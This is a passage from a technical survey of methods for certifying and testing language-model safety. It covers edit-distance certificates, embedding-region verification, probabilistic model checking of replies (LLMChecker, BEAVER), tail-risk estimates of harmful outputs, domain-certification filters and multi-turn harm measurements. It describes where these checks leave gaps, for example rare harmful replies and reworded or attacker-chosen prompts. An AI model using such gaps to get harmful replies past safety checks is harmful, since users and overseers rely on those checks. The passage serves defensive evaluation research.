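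A 100-character text over the 95 printable characters of a standard keyboard can be changed by a single-character edit in about 19,000 ways: 9,400 replacements, about 9,500 insertions and up to 100 deletions. About 2 × 10^8 texts are two edits away, and checking them all at a million texts a second would take about three minutes. At the same rate, checking those three edits away would take about two weeks, and those four edits away about 170 years.

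Interval bounds fail here, as they do with a few changed pixels, because the boxes together would contain every text of that length. Insertions and deletions are a further problem because they shift all the characters after them.

*Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) avoids boxes by limiting how much a single edit can change the network's scores. Suppose the correct label's score is 3.5 points above the next highest, and no edit can change this lead by more than 1 point. After three edits the lead is still at least 0.5, so the label stays the same. The maximum change per edit is a Lipschitz constant. Once it is known, one forward pass gives the certified radius for any text.

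The method, LipsLev, works on convolutional networks that read text character by character. The filters cover every window of five or ten neighbouring characters, and the network adds up the results. An inserted character shifts the later windows but doesn't change their contents, so it affects only the few windows that contain it. LipsLev calculates how much each layer can amplify a change and multiplies these factors to get the network's constant. During training, the researchers divide each layer's output by its factor, which keeps the constant at or below 1.

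They tested networks with a single convolutional layer on four collections of text. For each collection, the table shows the version with the most proofs at distance two. All figures are percentages of texts.

| Collection | Correct when unaltered | Correct for every single edit, by enumeration | Proved for one edit | Proved for two edits | Correct after a two-edit attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
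| AG-News (news topics) | 74.8 | 62.1 | 38.8 | 13.9 | 46.5 |
| SST-2 (sentences from film reviews) | 69.7 | 45.2 | 18.7 | 1.8 | 26.1 |
| IMDB (whole film reviews) | 69.6 | 61.0 | 28.7 | 6.8 | 52.2 |
| Fake-News (true and false articles) | 98.0 | 92.0 | 91.3 | 75.3 | 79.3 |

For a single edit, enumeration is the better check if there is time for it, because it gives the exact answer. It took about 29 seconds per AG-News text, whereas LipsLev took a hundredth of a second but missed more than a third of the safe texts. Enumeration ran out of time at distance two, where the largest AG-News neighbourhood would grow from 85,686 texts to several billion. The true share of safe texts at distance two is between the values in the last two columns, which are far apart for every collection except Fake-News.

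Fake-News also gave the largest radii. In a test on 1,000 articles, LipsLev certified 56 percent against three edits, 24 percent against five and 4 percent against ten. Longer texts are generally easier to certify, probably because each character matters less.

These guarantees greatly reduce accuracy. With ordinary training, similar networks labelled 86 to 89 percent of SST-2 sentences correctly, but LipsLev could not prove any guarantees for them. Limiting the constant reduced accuracy to between 63 and 67 percent, not far above the 55.7 percent for a network that always gives the same answer. Adding layers made both accuracy and certification worse.

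LipsLev doesn't work for transformers because one edit can change how the tokenizer splits the text, and a standard transformer has no finite Lipschitz constant. Random deletion avoids both problems because it needs only the classifier's predictions. *CERT-ED* (2024) uses random deletion to certify edit distance for text classifiers, and finds that replacements are the worst case for its bound. Like other certificates based on majority votes over random copies, this one is statistical and doesn't cover the original classifier.

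### Small edits and opposite meanings

Edit distance is a poor measure of difference in meaning. Take the sentence "These pills are safe with wine". Inserting "not" before "safe" takes four character edits, counting the space, and reverses the advice. The paraphrase "You can drink wine while taking this medicine" gives the same advice as the original, but it is 15 characters longer, so it is at least 15 edits away. Any radius large enough to include the paraphrase also includes the sentence with the opposite meaning.

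Even a one-letter edit can change a sentence's meaning, as from "The bridge is now safe" to "The bridge is not safe", so a smaller radius doesn't solve the problem. A classifier that judges whether the bridge is safe should give these sentences different answers, and should therefore fail a robustness check even at an edit distance of one. Images usually avoid this problem because the radius can be set too small to turn a 3 into an 8.

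How much this matters depends on the labels. An article about football is still about football if someone inserts "not", so the property makes sense for a topic classifier. It is much less suitable for a classifier that judges whether advice is dangerous.

### Regions around a sentence's embedding

Another approach measures distance between sentence embeddings. A network called an encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and its training is meant to give sentences with similar meanings nearby vectors. A second, smaller network can then classify the vectors. Verification tools built for images also work on this second network, because its input is a list of numbers.

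But a point near a picture is usually another picture, whereas most points near a sentence's vector correspond to no sentence at all. Casadio and colleagues call this the embedding gap. They also use the term for the opposite problem, when the encoder places sentences with different meanings close together. For each problem they define a measure:

- Generalisability is the percentage of a set of new sentences with the right meaning whose vectors lie inside the regions being checked.
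- Embedding error is the percentage of regions that contain the vector of at least one sentence from the wrong class.

They tested both on two safety tasks. In one, a classifier must recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, so that a chatbot can answer truthfully. In the other, it must recognise medical questions. The classifier was a small two-layer network that took vectors of 30 numbers as input.

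They first drew a cube around the vector of each training question, letting every number in the vector change by up to 0.005. They then generated variants of the questions by adding typing errors and altering words, and for the medical questions also by rephrasing, and counted how many fell inside the cubes. Larger cubes, of radius 0.05, contained far more variants, but the verification tool could prove almost nothing about them.

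| Region around each question | Machine questions: variants inside | Machine questions: regions proved | Medical questions: variants inside | Medical questions: regions proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, radius 0.005 | 1.95% | 88.67% | 0.09% | 97.86% |
| Cube, radius 0.05 | 38.47% | 0.00% | 28.49% | 5.00% |
| Box fitted to variants | 47.67% | 1.80% | 28.74% | 50.09% |

The small medical cubes contained only 10 of 11,209 variants. Reporting only the share of regions proved would give a success rate of almost 98 percent for regions that contain hardly any other sentences. Multiplying the radius by ten multiplies the volume of a 30-dimensional cube by 10^30, which helps explain why the larger cubes are so much harder to prove.

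The last row shows their alternative, semantic subspaces. For each question, they generated several variants, computed their vectors, and drew the smallest box around them, after rotating the axes to tighten it. A box can be wide in directions where harmless rewording moves the vector, and narrow in others. For the machine questions, these boxes had about the same volume as the larger cubes but contained more variants, and the tool could prove more of the boxes.

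Marabou, a more precise tool, proved more of the fitted boxes, 11.69 percent for the machine questions and 61.57 percent for the medical ones. After the researchers trained the classifier against the worst points in such boxes, Marabou proved 45.12 and 82.24 percent. These results are much better than those for cubes of similar size. But the test variants came from the same questions as the boxes and partly from the same rules, so the results are weak evidence of how often a new user's wording would fall inside a box.

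The researchers also added rephrasings by a language model, Vicuna, and checked whether the proved regions contained sentences of the wrong class. At most 3 of 3,400 regions for questions about being a machine did, and none of the medical regions did. One of these machine regions contained a variant of "Are you a chump?". The classifier provably gives every point in that region the same label, so it is certain to mislabel this sentence.

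The low error rate depends partly on which sentences the researchers tried and on whether the variants were labeled correctly. Two people checked a sample of Vicuna's rephrasings of the machine questions and judged that only 78 and 70 percent kept the original label. Vicuna also changed the meaning of the medical question "Where did my period go??" in a rephrasing that suggested the user had misplaced it.

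Whether a negated sentence is a suitable variant depends on the task. Casadio and colleagues included negated sentences among the variants of the machine questions, since "Can u tell me if you are not a chatbot?" still asks about the chatbot's identity. They excluded negated sentences for the medical questions, because "no pain when straightening knee" describes a different condition from the original.

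Encoders often fail to make this distinction. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes common text encoders as insensitive to negation, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) calls the problem "negation blindness". In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), which studies models that match sound recordings to written descriptions, a negated description was at least as close to the version without the negation as to a true paraphrase. A region large enough to include paraphrases may therefore also include the opposite statement, as with edit distance. Special training can reduce the problem, but a certificate for the classifier can't show whether the encoder still has the problem.

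Nobody can turn a region back into a list of sentences, so it is also hard to know in advance which sentences the region covers. To check whether the region covers a new question, the system has to compute the question's vector, and it could then run the small classifier on that vector instead.

### Certificates for large language models

Certificates for changed text are still mainly for classifiers, and the exact ones are for small classifiers. In Casadio and colleagues' survey of earlier work, the largest networks with exact certificates had about a million parameters, and the largest with statistical certificates had about a billion. Some recent methods apply to large language models, but they usually use the model as a classifier, asking it to choose one of a few labels.

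For example, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical certificate for replaced words. Like the defence by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, it hides random words in many copies of a text and takes a majority vote. Before the vote, it fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word and discards copies whose meaning seems to differ from most others. Its bound follows earlier work that leaves the gaps blank, so a changed word can't affect the copies that hide it. But in CluCERT, changing "safe" to "dangerous" also changes the synonym that fills the gap, so the change can affect every copy. As described, the method therefore doesn't guarantee the label against arbitrary replacements.

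Cheng and colleagues likewise certify a choice between "safe", "harmful" and abstaining. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) gives certificates for random changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning. These are weaker than certificates against changes chosen by an adversary. The paper leaves long replies to future work.

Written replies are harder to certify because each token affects all the later ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains this difficulty for a different threat, changes to the training data. The simplest property to certify is that no token of the reply changes, but this counts harmless rewording as a failure. A more useful property would allow rewording but forbid a changed fact, such as a dose of 2.3 grams instead of 2.2. Certifying that property against changes to the prompt would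 require a definition of "same meaning" for both the prompt and the reply.

Researchers usually test large models on a sample of altered prompts. A tool called *perturber* (2026) offers 68 standard alterations, such as typing errors and formatting changes, and measures how well each preserves the meaning. Its description cites a study by Romanou and colleagues in which such changes reduced accuracy by up to 12 percent, and a single type of alteration reversed the ranking of two models in 63 percent of cases. These tests can find failures in models far too large for exact certificates, but they do not guarantee how a model will behave on prompts outside the sample.

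Casadio and colleagues suggest placing a small verified classifier in front of a large model. If the classifier labels a question as medical, for instance, the system can send it to a program with fixed answers. As with erase-and-check, the guarantee covers only the classifier.

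## Output length and probability: LLMChecker and BEAVER

A language model that samples its tokens can give many different replies to the same prompt. The possible replies form a tree that starts from the empty reply and branches at each step into every token that could come next. A limit on length makes the tree finite, but the number of replies still grows with the limit as fast as the number of prompts does. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 4 × 10^169 possible replies of 32 tokens.

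However, the network also gives each reply a probability, and most replies are extremely unlikely. A checker can therefore follow only the more likely branches and record the total probability of the branches it skips.

### Keeping the likeliest tokens at each step

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs*, did this with a tool called LLMChecker. It runs the network on a starting text and keeps the most likely next tokens until their combined probability reaches a threshold α or it has kept k tokens. It then appends each kept token to a separate copy of the text and repeats the procedure on each copy until it has added L tokens.

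The result is a Markov chain, a set of states (here, texts) with the probability of moving from each state to the next. A program called a model checker can compute exact probabilities for such a chain. Users write their question in PCTL, a logic for describing the probability of future events. They might ask how likely the text is to lean towards male terms at some point.

The method relies on probability being concentrated in a few tokens. In Google's Gemma models, the three most likely tokens had a combined probability of more than 90 percent on average across 153 sample prompts. But a test with the starting text "The player won because" and the settings α = 0.8, k = 15 and L = 5 showed that concentration varies greatly between models.

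| Model | States | Time to build the description of the chain | Probability of a male-leaning text |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 11 | 2 seconds | 0 |
| Gemma-7B | 94 | 7 seconds | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | 16,913 | 44 minutes | 0.20% |
| Genstruct-7B | 28,528 | 51 minutes | 2.24% |
| Llama-2-7B | 188,108 | 5.3 hours | 0.03% |
| Mistral-7B | 255,085 | 6.4 hours | 3.65% |

Model checking then took another seven hours for Mistral-7B. Under the same three limits, Mistral-7B's chain had over 20,000 times as many states as BERT's. BERT and Gemma-7B had the two smallest chains, but they gave no useful output for this text, so their small size isn't evidence of good behaviour.

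When LLMChecker drops tokens, it assigns their probability to a terminal state, where the chain stops. At α = 0.8, each step can drop up to 20 percent of the remaining probability, or more if k stops the selection before it reaches α. After five steps, the remaining branches may hold only 0.8^5, or 33 percent, of the original probability. Mistral-7B's 3.65 percent is therefore a lower bound, and the true figure could be much higher. A result of zero means only that the kept branches contain no male-leaning text.

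In one small comparison, the dropped branches made little difference to the measured probability. Gross and colleagues checked Gemma-2B with L = 2 and α = 0.9, first with almost no limit on the number of tokens and then with k = 9. The number of states fell from 9,637 to 499, and the measured probability fell from 0.5 to 0.4 percent.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) uses the dropped probability to bound the probability that a reply has a given property. The lower bound is the total probability of the kept replies that have the property. The upper bound adds the dropped probability, as if every dropped reply had the property too.

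The test used a small GPT-2 model with 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. Only 7,840 different part descriptions exist, which is few enough to build a chain for every part not used in training or validation. After training on 15 percent of the parts, the model planned every test part correctly when it always chose the most likely token. But it still assigned more than 9 percent of its probability to other plans, which sampling could produce.

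The chains also shrank as the model learned, from an average of 934 states after training on 78 parts to 55 after 392 parts and 16 after 784. So the number of cases within these limits depends largely on how certain the model is.

### Extending the likeliest reply first

LLMChecker applies the same threshold to every branch, so it may spend as much effort on an unlikely branch as on a likely one. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *BEAVER*, avoid this by always extending the likeliest unfinished reply. Their tool, which they revised in November 2026, takes a prompt and a program that decides whether a finished reply is safe. It maintains two bounds on the probability of a safe reply:

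- The lower bound is the total probability of the finished replies that the program has judged safe.
- The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has judged unsafe.

In the paper's example, a user asks for a command that lists all the files in a folder. A reply counts as unsafe if it contains "rm" (which deletes files), "chmod" (which changes who may use a file), or the location of a password file. The first forward pass gives "ls" a probability of 60 percent, "echo" 15 percent and "rm" 12 percent.

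BEAVER extends "ls" first because it is the most likely. After eight forward passes, it has found three safe replies: "ls -la" with 30 percent, "ls" alone with 18 percent and "echo ~" with 10 percent. It has also found one unsafe reply, "rm -rf /home", with 9 percent. The probability of a safe reply is therefore between 58 and 91 percent. BEAVER then stops because no remaining branch has more than 6 percent, which is below the example's cut-off of 8 percent.

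For some properties, BEAVER can classify a reply before it is finished. Nothing that follows "rm" can make this reply safe, so BEAVER can immediately count the whole branch as unsafe. Doing the same for "chmod" lowers the upper bound to 83 percent and saves three forward passes.

### Why the number of forward passes stays manageable

The cut-off is called the tolerance, ε. BEAVER has to extend every unfinished reply whose probability is above ε, and a short calculation gives an upper limit on how many there can be.

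Fewer than 1/ε beginnings of any given length can have a probability above ε. A reply has at most one beginning of each length, so the probabilities of all possible beginnings of that length add up to at most 1. For example, if ε is 0.001, the probabilities of 1,000 three-token beginnings, each above ε, would add up to more than 1, which is impossible.

BEAVER runs the network on unfinished replies of 0 to L − 1 tokens. There are L such lengths, so the total is

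forward passes < L/ε.

For L = 32 and ε = 0.001, this gives fewer than 32,000 forward passes, regardless of vocabulary size. After each pass, BEAVER drops the least likely next tokens to save memory but still counts their probability in the upper bound.

No tool that builds the tree one forward pass at a time can reach the same tolerance in fewer passes than BEAVER. Any such tool must extend every beginning whose probability is above ε, and BEAVER extends only these, because a continuation is never more likely than the text it continues.

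The L/ε limit doesn't guarantee a useful answer, though, because most of the probability may lie in replies that are each less likely than ε. Suppose a model gives every token of a reply a probability of 0.9. A 32-token reply then has a probability of 3.4 percent, but a 200-token reply has a probability of 7 × 10^-10. If every reply were as unlikely as the 200-token one, confirming half of the total probability would require finding about 700 million replies.

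### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks, using 300 prompts for each:

- In the privacy task, a reply was unsafe if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails. Replies had at most 16 tokens.
- In the code task, the model continued a program in C or C++, and a set of rules searched for insecure code. Replies had at most 32 tokens.
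- In the toxicity task, the model completed a sentence, and a classifier scored the text. Replies again had at most 32 tokens.

The prompts included instructions that pushed the model to misbehave. BEAVER labelled a prompt safe if it could prove that safe replies had at least 90 percent of the probability, and risky if it could prove that they had less. If it could prove neither, the prompt was left undecided. The tolerance was 0.01 for privacy and 0.001 for the other tasks, where BEAVER could use up to 2,500 forward passes per prompt.

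For comparison, the researchers also drew random replies and added up the exact probabilities of the distinct ones. The table shows the results for toxicity, with bounds averaged over the 300 prompts.

| Model | BEAVER's bounds | Prompts left open | Bounds from sampling | Prompts left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.684 to 0.908 | 104 | 0.654 to 0.997 | 158 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.031 to 0.317 | 18 | 0.020 to 0.954 | 248 |
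| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.004 to 0.394 | 38 | 0.002 to 0.977 | 268 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.566 to 0.786 | 133 | 0.552 to 0.996 | 232 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.022 to 0.237 | 20 | 0.011 to 0.972 | 266 |

BEAVER proved 7.6 times as many prompts risky as sampling did, with less than a quarter of the forward passes, and took about two minutes per prompt. For code, it proved only 1.2 times as many risky. For privacy, the two methods reached nearly the same verdicts, but sampling needed 13 times as many forward passes.

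Sampling does badly here partly because it draws the same replies repeatedly. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) makes the same point about searching for good answers, arguing that random draws return duplicates, whereas the most likely distinct replies have the highest total probability of any set of the same size.

But the comparison also sets sampling a harder task than necessary. A budget of 2,500 forward passes is enough to generate 78 replies of 32 tokens. If 50 of them were toxic, one could conclude almost beyond doubt, using ordinary statistics and without adding up exact probabilities, that the true rate exceeds 10 percent. BEAVER's main advantage over such an estimate is that its bounds don't depend on which replies happen to be sampled.

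Many of BEAVER's intervals are still wide. For Gemma-3-12B on toxicity, 29 percent of the probability remained unresolved on average. This rarely affected the verdict, because even the upper bound was far below 90 percent. In the code task, 120 to 161 of the 300 prompts remained undecided, depending on the model.

A smaller tolerance ε reduces the unresolved probability, but slowly. For Qwen3-4B on code, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 lowered the unresolved probability from 39 to 15 percent and raised the average number of forward passes from 219 to 6,126. On toxicity, the unresolved probability fell only from 27 to 18 percent, while the passes rose from 82 to 4,068. If that trend continued, halving the remaining 18 percent would take about 50 times as much computation again.

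Even harmless replies can be hard to prove safe. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They sampled the reasoning and used BEAVER only on the answer. In 301 cases, one Qwen3 model's reasoning ended with a decision to refuse a toxic request, but BEAVER could prove the answer safe in only one of them. A refusal can be worded in so many ways that the probability of each wording falls below ε.

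### A rare reply need not be a small one

Probability can formally serve as a measure of size. We can define the size of a reply with probability p as log2(1/p) bits, so less likely replies are larger. A tolerance of 0.001 then corresponds to a scope of about 10 bits.

This is a different notion of size from Alloy's. A stock phrase of thirty words can be far more likely than a one-word reply, so a limit on probability restricts how rare a reply may be, but not how long or complicated it is. A short, simple failure falls outside the scope if the model rarely produces it.

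Retraining the model also changes the size of a reply, whereas repairing a design in Alloy leaves the number of objects in each instance unchanged. Safety training can reduce the probability of a harmful reply from one in ten to one in a million, which moves the reply out of scope without eliminating it. For a probability cut-off, the small-scope hypothesis would be that most flaws show up in some likely reply. Safety training makes this less plausible, because developers mostly find and correct the bad replies that appear often.

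Many requests that a model usually handles safely seem to get a harmful reply occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, a judge program classified its reply as harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers drew 10,000 random replies to each request, at least one was harmful for 74 percent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

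Some of these cases may be errors by the judge. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would flag at least one reply to about 63 percent of requests even if the model never misbehaved.

A search can also look for harmful replies. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) finds a direction associated with harm by comparing the network's internal activity on harmful and harmless replies. The search then prioritizes branches that are both likely and strongly aligned with this direction. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful replies it finds gives a valid lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply, even if the direction predicts harm poorly.

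For one dangerous request, the method proved that Llama-3.2-3B gives a harmful reply with a probability of at least 4 × 10^-7. The test counted a reply as harmful if it contained any of a few listed terms. Random sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no such reply. For another request, to Microsoft's Phi-4, the proved minimum was only about 2 × 10^-14.

These replies are far too rare for BEAVER to find at a tolerance of 0.001. BEAVER's bounds remain correct, because the unresolved probability includes these replies, but it can't show whether they exist. Nazeri and colleagues' search can show that they exist, but it can never prove a prompt safe. It also proved fewer prompts risky than BEAVER did in Wadhwa and colleagues' own comparison. For Gemma-3-12B, for example, it proved 20 of 50 toxicity prompts risky, while BEAVER proved 47. The comparison checked only whether unsafe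 replies had a total probability above 10 percent, so it did not measure how well either tool finds rare ones.

### Why rarity can still be a sensible limit

An attacker can exploit a flaw in a browser design no matter how unusual the sequence of events it requires. But someone who sends a fixed prompt to a language model can't choose which reply the software samples. If a harmful reply has a probability of 10^-12, they would need a trillion attempts on average to get it. For many purposes, such a reply matters less than a much longer one that appears every day.

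The risk of a harmful reply depends on its probability and the number of requests. Angell and colleagues calculate that a harmful reply with a probability of one in a million would appear about once a day in a system that answers a million such requests daily. To rule this out, a developer has to limit the total probability of all harmful replies to less than one in a million. BEAVER would have to resolve nearly all of the remaining probability to prove that limit, and it fell far short of this in its experiments on toxicity and code.

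Sampling can estimate smaller probabilities, though without the same guarantee. Angell and colleagues alter a copy of the model so that it produces harmful replies more often, sample from the copy, and weight each reply by how much more or less likely the original model is to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the probability of a bad reply for each of a set of test prompts, and extrapolates from the highest values to a larger number of prompts. For misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts made from 900 prompts were within a factor of ten of the highest probability among 90,000 prompts. The method assumes that the prompts in use resemble those in the test.

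Some failures are also inherently likely. A model that has memorised a passage gives each next word a high probability, so searching the most likely replies is a good way to find copied text. LLMChecker, for instance, gave a 33 percent probability that Gemma-7B would closely follow the opening of the novel *Lolita* for five tokens, compared with 6 percent for Gemma-2B. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) uses a similar search to add up the probability of near copies. BEAVER's privacy task, in which the model had to complete an email address, was comparable and needed only 19 forward passes per prompt on average.

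All these probabilities depend on the prompt. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude. An attacker who can choose the prompt may therefore find one that makes a rare reply common.

Wadhwa and colleagues draw their 300 prompts at random from a larger collection. For each of the five models, they conclude with 95 percent confidence that at least 42 percent of the privacy prompts in the collection are risky. This bound does not apply to prompts outside the collection.

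### Limiting a reply's probability for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, add a filter to a model to keep it on its intended subject, such as medical questions. They prove a bound for the filtered model that holds for every prompt, including those written by an attacker. The bound applies to one given reply at a time.

The filter uses a second, much smaller language model, called the guide, which has been trained only on text about that subject. The main model proposes a reply y to a prompt x with probability P(y | x). The guide computes G(y), the probability of the same text without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the filter accepts it only if

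P(y | x) ≤ 2^(cN) × G(y),

where c is a chosen threshold. If the filter rejects the reply, the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The guarantee follows almost directly. In a single try, the system can give the reply y only if the filter accepts it, and then its probability is at most 2^(cN) × G(y). With up to T tries, the probability is at most T times as large:

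probability of replying y to x ≤ T × 2^(cN) × G(y).

The right-hand side doesn't contain x, so the limit is the same for every possible prompt, and nobody has to enumerate or search them.

Suppose a reply has 20 tokens, with c = 5 and T = 1. If the reply is off-topic, the guide might give each token an average probability of 2^-10, about one in a thousand. The limit is then 2^(100 − 200) = 2^-100, or about 8 × 10^-31. If the reply is on-topic and the guide gives each token 2^-3, the limit is 2^40, which doesn't restrict the reply because a probability can't exceed 1.

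In tests on Shakespeare's plays, computing news and medical questions, at least 95 percent of off-subject replies had a limit below 10^-10, but the filter also rejected 10 percent of suitable replies. On a medical benchmark, the unfiltered model answered 73.4 percent of questions correctly. Requiring a limit of 10^-5 for every off-subject reply in the test set reduced the score to 66.7 percent, and requiring 10^-10 reduced it to 47.7 percent.

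A low limit on the probability of each reply doesn't guarantee a low total probability. There could be ten billion ways to word an off-topic answer, and if each had a limit of 10^-10, the limits would add up to 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't compute this sum, so they certify only the replies in a finite test set.

The guide also evaluates a reply without its question. The filter might therefore accept "Once a year" as a reply to "How often should I shower?", because the same words may be a good answer to a question about tax returns. The guide is also poor at assessing whether advice is right, because a small guide often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning.

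## Number of turns in a conversation

BEAVER's bounds apply to a model's reply to one fixed prompt. A chat can continue after that reply, and an obvious way to limit its length is to limit the number of turns, or exchanges between the user and the model.

### Counting conversations

A turn has no fixed size. A five-token question and a pasted 50,000-token contract each count as one turn. Knowing only the maximum number of turns therefore gives little idea of how many conversations are possible. Even if every user message had exactly three tokens, five messages drawn from a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens could form about 3 × 10^79 sequences.

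A check also has to limit the messages themselves. Suppose the user picks each message from a list of ten. Over five turns, there are 100,000 possible message sequences. If the model always gave the same reply to the same text, there would also be 100,000 conversations. But if we sample ten replies to each message, every turn multiplies the number of conversations by 10 × 10 = 100, so five turns give 100^5 = 10^10. At one second per reply, generating the 100,000 conversations would take about 31 hours, and generating the 10^10 would take about 320 years. Even ten replies are only a small sample of what the model could write.

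*Conversational Complexity for Assessing Risk in Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a conversation from the user's side of it, which is only the user's messages. Running each of the 100,000 message sequences once covers everything a user could send within the limits, but shows only one of the many conversations each sequence could lead to.

### Splitting one task over several messages

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do worse when a user provides the same information bit by bit. For each of six tasks, such as writing a Python function or solving a school maths problem, they split about 100 instructions into pieces. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out when he will have 60. In the first piece, the user asks only how long it will be before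 Jay is ready for a snowball fight. Later pieces give his speed, the target and the melting rate.

Each model received the instructions in three forms:

- the original instruction in one message
- all the pieces in one message, as a bulleted list
- the pieces one at a time, over several turns

The bulleted list is a control. Splitting an instruction changes its wording and might lose information, but that would lower the score for the list as well. In the third form, a small language model played the user and chose which piece to reveal next. The conversation ended when the model being tested gave a correct answer or no pieces were left.

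The researchers tested 15 models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 conversations. With the list, models achieved 95.1 percent of their original scores on average. With the pieces spread over several turns, scores were 39 percent lower than the original ones, and every model did worse on every task. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

| Task | Original message | Pieces in one message | Pieces over several turns |
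|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Calls to other programs | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Maths problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries of documents | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

In the snowball problem, for example, a model that answers before it learns about the melting will say three hours, but the correct answer is five. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too much on their earlier answers.

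Models don't always do worse when a task is spread over several turns. In another test, the user gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini a ten-sentence German document to translate, two sentences at a time. Neither model did noticeably worse than when it got the whole document at once. The earlier translations stay valid when new sentences arrive, whereas the detail about melting changes the answer to the snowball problem.

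Results also varied greatly between runs of the same task. For each instruction, Laban and colleagues compared a model's 90th and 10th percentile scores over ten runs. Splitting the instruction lowered the 90th percentile score by 16 percent on average but more than doubled the gap, to about 50 points. A model that fails in one conversation may therefore succeed in another that contains the same information.

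Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. For GPT-4o, it reduced the gap to 2.8 points when the whole instruction came in one message. With split instructions, the gap was still 29.7 points, even with the simulated user's temperature also at zero. Models at temperature zero don't always give the same output for the same input, and one different token in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation. So one run of each of the 100,000 message sequences could miss failures even at temperature zero.

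Newer models have the same weakness. Laban's team repeated the test in early 2026 on models from GPT-5 onward. According to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, the drop shrank from 39 to 33 percent, and some models lost only 10 to 20 percent on Python tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, used the same six kinds of task and measured drops of 13.7 points out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5 and 22.4 for the much smaller Qwen3-14B. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found a drop on questions that require the model to combine several facts, whether or not it could look up documents.

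### Are two turns enough to reveal the failure?

To see how many turns it takes for the problem to appear, Laban and colleagues chose 31 instructions and split each into two pieces, then three, and so on up to eight, keeping the information the same. The table shows the 90th and 10th percentile scores for some of these splits.

| Pieces | GPT-4o, 90th percentile | GPT-4o, 10th percentile | GPT-4o-mini, 90th percentile | GPT-4o-mini, 10th percentile |
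|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 81 | 90 | 58 |
| 2 | 87 | 38 | 68 | 23 |
| 3 | 91 | 45 | 77 | 13 |
| 4 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 16 |
| 8 | 90 | 19 | 69 | 13 |

The failure is already clear with two pieces, which favours small scopes. A tester who tried only two-turn conversations would have found it but underestimated how badly GPT-4o does in its worst runs with eight pieces.

But each message in these two-turn conversations held a lot of information, because Laban and colleagues had selected only instructions that could be split into eight pieces, whereas a typical instruction in their collection has three to five. They note that this may explain why the scores fell so sharply at two pieces and changed less afterwards. Splitting a simpler request in two might lower scores much less, so the amount of information in the task may matter as much as the number of turns.

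### Certifying conversations over a graph of questions

Laban and colleagues measured how well models do useful work. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, estimated how often a conversation leads to a harmful reply. They made the problem finite by replacing free text with a fixed list of questions.

They used 68 scenarios, 28 about chemical and biological weapons and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they assembled 100 questions related to a dangerous request and arranged them in a graph. Two questions were linked if their sentence embeddings were fairly similar, but not so similar that one nearly repeated the other. A simulated user started at one question and followed links to the next, as a person might move between related topics. The model answered each question with the earlier questions and replies in its context window.

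A conversation has five questions, so each scenario allows up to 100^5, or 10^10, sequences. Wang and colleagues drew 50 at random for each scenario and had GPT-4o judge the replies. They then used the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion. If 31 of 50 conversations are harmful, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the probability of a harmful conversation is 47 to 75 percent.

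The paper compares several rules for choosing the questions. The table gives the results for the simplest one, a random walk along the links. Each entry is the median interval over the scenarios for that subject.

| Model | Chemical and biological | Cybercrime |
|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.1 to 10.6% | 0.1 to 10.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1 to 10.6% | 12.3 to 37.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7.2 to 29.1% | 22.9 to 50.8% |
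| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.6 to 35.9% | 26.4 to 54.8% |
| Mistral Large | 31.8 to 60.7% | 40.3 to 69.1% |
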